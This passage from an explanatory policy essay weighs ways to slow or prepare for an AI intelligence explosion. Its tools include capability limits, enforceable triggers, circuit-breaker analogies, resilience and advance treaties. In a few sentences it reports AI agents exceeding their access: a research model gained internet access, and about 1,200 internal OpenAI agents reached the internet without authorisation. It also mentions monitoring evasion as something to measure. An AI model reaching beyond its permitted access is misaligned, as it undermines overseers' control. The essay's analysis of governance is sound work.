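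Kaplan's objections of 4 December are harder to resolve. He welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable.

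A minimum limit on loss could block a less capable model and allow a more capable one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while its o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and a score of 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

This rules out loss as the only measure, but Pachocki also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would combine several, covering general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two therefore disagree less than it first appears. Neither has settled how to combine the measures. If crossing any one counted as reaching the limit, adding measures would make the agreement stricter, but if companies could average them, each new measure would give a company another way to argue that it was still below the limit.

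Another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, prefers caps on computing power to limits on finished models. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, he argues that limits on models let research progress pile up, so that capability could jump as soon as somebody lifted the limits or stole the research. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks loss is a much better guide than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. If efficiency kept rising 2.51-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a fixed amount of computing power would support ten times as much AI work after two and a half years. To hold AI work constant, the cap would have to fall by 60% a year. But a cap would leave less computing power for experiments, so efficiency would probably rise more slowly.

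In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest other ways to slow an explosion. A country with a long lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment. Governments could require safety tests before release, although without an international agreement this would favour countries that had no such rule. Their most surprising suggestion is to start the explosion earlier. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to find later, and a shortage of chips would stop the feedback sooner. But starting earlier would also leave less time to prepare, and nobody knows how many improvements are left.

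No group of AI companies has yet tested an agreed limit. The closest example comes from a single company, OpenAI, which stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause shows that a leading company can stop for eleven days, but it gives little reason to think that several competitors would stop for a year.

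### Shortening the response lag

A response lag is the time needed to notice a change, agree what to do, and do it. People can often agree beforehand. Suppose that noticing a change takes three months, passing a law takes two years, and putting it into practice takes nine months. If the law already exists and comes into force on a signal, the lag falls from 36 months to 12. For something that doubles every seven months, growth during the lag falls from 35-fold to 3.3-fold.

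Stock exchanges have used such rules for decades. American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall by 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. But its members were judging their own rule, and no one can know how far prices would have fallen without it.

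China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and one for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both levels on the first day. Three days later, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The two levels were so close that traders had reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt, before the second could stop them from selling. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing use a model to show how an approaching halt can make prices swing more and so make the halt more likely.

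A limit on AI could have the same effect. A company that expected one to take effect in three months might hurry to finish its largest training run first. Companies would have less reason to race if the limit took effect without notice or before any of them came near it.

People have also tried to do the slow work early for vaccines. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Britain approved the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The plan is to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, agree on trial designs and keep factories ready, so that scientists only have to adapt a prototype to the new virus. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated with a model that meeting the goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2021.

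Two Ebola outbreaks in Uganda offer a partial test. Both involved the Sudan species of the virus, which had no approved vaccine. In 2022, trial doses arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak, when it was almost over. When the virus returned in January 2025, doses were already in Kampala and a trial began within four days. Almost all of the time saved came from work done between the outbreaks. But starting a trial is much easier than proving that a vaccine works and producing it for billions of people. Nobody has yet met the 100-day goal for a new virus, and even 100 days would be too long unless something quicker, such as distancing, slowed the spread first.

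Governments may find it hard to agree on anything in advance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules for AI may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The American trading halts fit this pattern. If it also holds for AI, the most useful work now may be to draft agreements that governments would reject today. In a crisis, they could then argue over a finished text instead of starting from nothing. However, the exchanges had a year after the crash to write their rule, and a fast process would not allow that long.

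The technical part of a response can be fast. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The remaining delay is the time someone takes to give the order.

### What makes a trigger enforceable?

A trigger is supposed to remove that delay by fixing in advance the condition that sets off an action. Anthropic has one for AI-driven research. According to Cotra, its threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when it is plausible that the automation of research, rather than more computing power, caused the speed-up.

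The threshold has already led to a dispute. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

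METR found it plausible in its November review that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has passed it.

Much of this disagreement comes from leaving the burden of proof open. METR's main published estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty stays the same in proportion, a threshold of 2 could mean any of these:

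| The trigger applies when | Central estimate needed |
|---|---|
| any part of the 95% range is above 2 | 1.4 |
| the central estimate is above 2 | 2.0 |
| the whole 95% range is above 2 | 2.5 |

At 1.9, only the first version, which required the company to prove it was below the threshold, would have made it act. Under the second, critics would still have been waiting for data to prove that the company was above the threshold.

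The wording of the condition can matter just as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labor of machine-learning researchers. They worry that people would otherwise never agree, during a series of modest advances, that something serious was happening. But *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports two figures from Anthropic that would put the start at very different dates. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the company's approved code. The share of research work that AI did with only light supervision was 26% in August, up from 1% in March. If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach half in January 2027, at least eight months after the share of code did.

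A trading halt has neither problem. Everyone can see the index, the calculation takes a fraction of a second, and trading stops automatically. Firms that would lose money from a halt cannot delay it. Anthropic, by contrast, writes its own threshold, takes most of the measurements and decides which of them outsiders may read. Its August report also lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for the change, but a rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it as it approaches the limit.

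An enforceable trigger would therefore need an outside body with access to the data and the authority to declare that a company had crossed the threshold. The required action would have to follow without a new decision, and ignoring it would have to be worse for the company than complying. METR's agreement with Anthropic supplies some of the access, but METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information, so readers know where evidence is missing.

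In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. This would make a trigger much easier to check, but enforcing it would still require a law or a contract with penalties.

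### Limiting the damage

Some measures are useful even if every limit and trigger fails. Suppose that prevention works with probability q, and that resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it, removes a share s of the damage when prevention fails. If D is the damage without either, then

expected damage = (1 − q)·(1 − s)·D

If q and s are both 0.5, the expected damage is a quarter of D. Raising either to 0.6 lowers it to a fifth, so the two improvements are equally valuable. Resilience also helps against shocks unrelated to AI. But for some outcomes s is close to zero. Hospitals and backup power stations would do little for people who had permanently lost control to an AI system or a dictator.

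It is also hard to tell in advance how resilient a country is. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic readiness. Both then suffered some of the heaviest losses among rich countries.

A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have reduced infections by about 40%. But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, so the study could not show that trust was the cause.

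Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, reached a more favourable conclusion using excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected, and adjusting for age. Rich countries tend to have high scores, but their older populations and more complete death records make their results look worse in raw counts of reported deaths. On the adjusted measure, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Some members of the team had helped to create the index, and richer countries have other advantages that could explain part of the result.

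Together, the studies suggest that capacity helps, but much less than the 2019 ranking implied. An index can record whether a country has laboratories and an emergency plan, but it is much harder to score whether leaders will use the plan and people will follow it. Governments preparing for AI could make the same mistake if they counted plans without rehearsing them. Realistic exercises would test preparation better, especially if they started with bad information and officials who disagreed.

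### Which decisions can wait for better AI?

The remaining measures involve making decisions in advance, such as those about space law or voting rights. On the "all or nothing" view this is wasted effort, because these decisions will not matter if superintelligent AI has harmful aims, and the AI can decide better than we can if its aims are good.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that will take many years to develop. If research became 100 times as productive, a year of today's work would take less than four days. They would also leave most work on advanced nanotechnology for later, but they want a few people to learn about it now.

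But some problems will arise before AI can solve them. AI of moderate ability might help a small group seize a country, and a more capable system built later would then belong to that group. People could also use AI to spread convincing falsehoods before anyone had AI good enough to counter them.

In other cases, the chance to solve a problem comes long before the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important treaty has been in force for almost 60 years, so the next could still apply when companies are ready to mine asteroids. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need years to learn a subject. Because terms of office also last for years, voters and company boards may choose the people who will be in charge during an explosion long before it starts.

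Uncertainty about who will win can also make agreement easier. The United States and China might each promise to share power if they reach superintelligence first. Someone with a 20% chance of controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but the winner would have no selfish reason to share once the race is over.

An example shows how the room for such a deal shrinks. Suppose each side values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that a quarter is worth half as much as everything. A side whose chance of winning is p will then accept any guaranteed share above p². The two sides can bargain over whatever is left after each gets its minimum.

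| Chances of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the other accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% and 20% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% and 5% | 90% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 99% and 1% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Many different deals would suit both sides when they are evenly matched, but hardly any would when one is almost certain to win. The example leaves out the hardest part, making the promise binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and hope that AI could help. The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly everyone might now support rules against a tiny group taking over the government, but once some people expect to belong to that group, they will oppose the rules.

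People can also affect how soon AI can help and who gets to use it. British and American civil servants who handle sensitive matters often cannot use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing the purchasing and secrecy rules could take too long during an explosion, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now. They also want developers to decide how AI should act in rare but critical cases, such as when a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional.

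MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers could soon lose this leverage, because companies need their labor today but would need it much less once AI did the research.

For problems that may never arise, countries can make agreements that take effect only under certain conditions. For example, they could accept limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Until then, they would give up almost nothing. The agreement needs a trigger that people can check, however, and the size of the space economy would be much easier to check than the start of an intelligence explosion.

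### What governments are being asked to do

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* contains the most prominent list of requests to governments. It summarises a paper that Alan Chan and more than 20 other researchers published through a University of Cambridge programme on 28 September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers have not committed to the requests.

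Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments would place auditors there and require regular reports on the pace of progress, the share of research that AI performs, how companies spend their research budgets, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. This seems the right place to start, because most other measures need this information and it is useful whether or not an explosion is coming.

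The second group of requests concerns the explosion itself. The researchers call for a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, for AI research to take place on isolated networks, and for a way to shut down dangerous experiments. They want governments to prepare international agreements to slow progress if necessary, and tools to verify compliance. These tools may take years to develop, so work on them has to begin well before anyone knows whether a treaty will be needed. Like OpenAI's proposal, the speed limit would require a way to measure speed, and nobody has agreed on one yet.

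They also ask governments to clarify how deterrence would work. A country that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI might threaten to attack before that happened. If neither side knew what the other would not tolerate, they could stumble into a war neither wanted.

The last group is about coping with the effects. It includes ensuring that AI follows the law, giving citizens the means to detect and challenge harmful uses, and writing emergency plans for cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". That seems likely for limits and treaties, but emergency plans written beforehand would still be useful.

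### The case for a different focus

Some writers think the attention to an intelligence explosion is misplaced. In September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post by Naam (2026), a sceptic of self-improving AI. In November Smith went further, arguing in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the explosion is the wrong thing to focus on.

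A good argument for this view is that many dangers depend on what AI can do, however it gained the ability. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus is just as much a threat after ten years of ordinary research as after one year of self-improvement. Better vaccines and stricter control of synthetic DNA would help in both cases. Governments could neglect such dangers while they spend years debating whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

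But speed still matters for preparations that take a long time. A country that needs five years to build vaccine factories will be ready in the ten-year case but not in the one-year case. So the explosion may be the wrong focus when deciding what to guard against, but it is still important when deciding how early to begin.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most detailed alternative. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They expect people to have time to adapt, and they recommend resilience over plans that assume sudden superintelligence.

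They object to those plans mainly because some would make society more fragile. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful AI, a single theft or bad decision could affect everyone, and far fewer people would have the experience to build defences. They also argue that many defences belong outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user wants to sell a product or steal passwords, but an email provider can scan for suspicious links and senders.

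The argument about slow adoption is strongest for the economy and weaker for dangers inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research long before anyone else adopts it. Stan describes an incident in which about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation, which did not depend on businesses changing how they work. The record of preparedness scores is also a problem for a strategy that relies mainly on resilience, because a government may believe it is much more resilient than it is.

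For all their differences, the two camps recommend many of the same things.

| Measure | Cambridge paper | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information from inside AI companies | Yes | Not a main proposal | Yes |
| More technical expertise in government | Not a main proposal | Yes | Yes |
| Defences against cyberattacks and other misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
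| Access to powerful AI for many people | Not a main proposal | Yes, except for dangerous knowledge | Yes |
| Deliberate limits on the pace of AI progress | Yes | Yes, under some conditions | No |

A planner can begin with the shared measures before deciding who is right about an explosion. Most cost little compared with the damage they could prevent, and they would still be useful if progress slowed. Limits on the pace of progress would delay the benefits of AI and may concentrate AI in fewer hands, so whether to adopt them depends much more on how likely a break is and how much warning people would get.

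Better reporting from AI companies could also narrow the disagreement. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the data should show AI doing a growing share of the research without a lasting acceleration in results. If the concern in the Cambridge paper is justified, the pace of results should keep rising as AI does more of the work.
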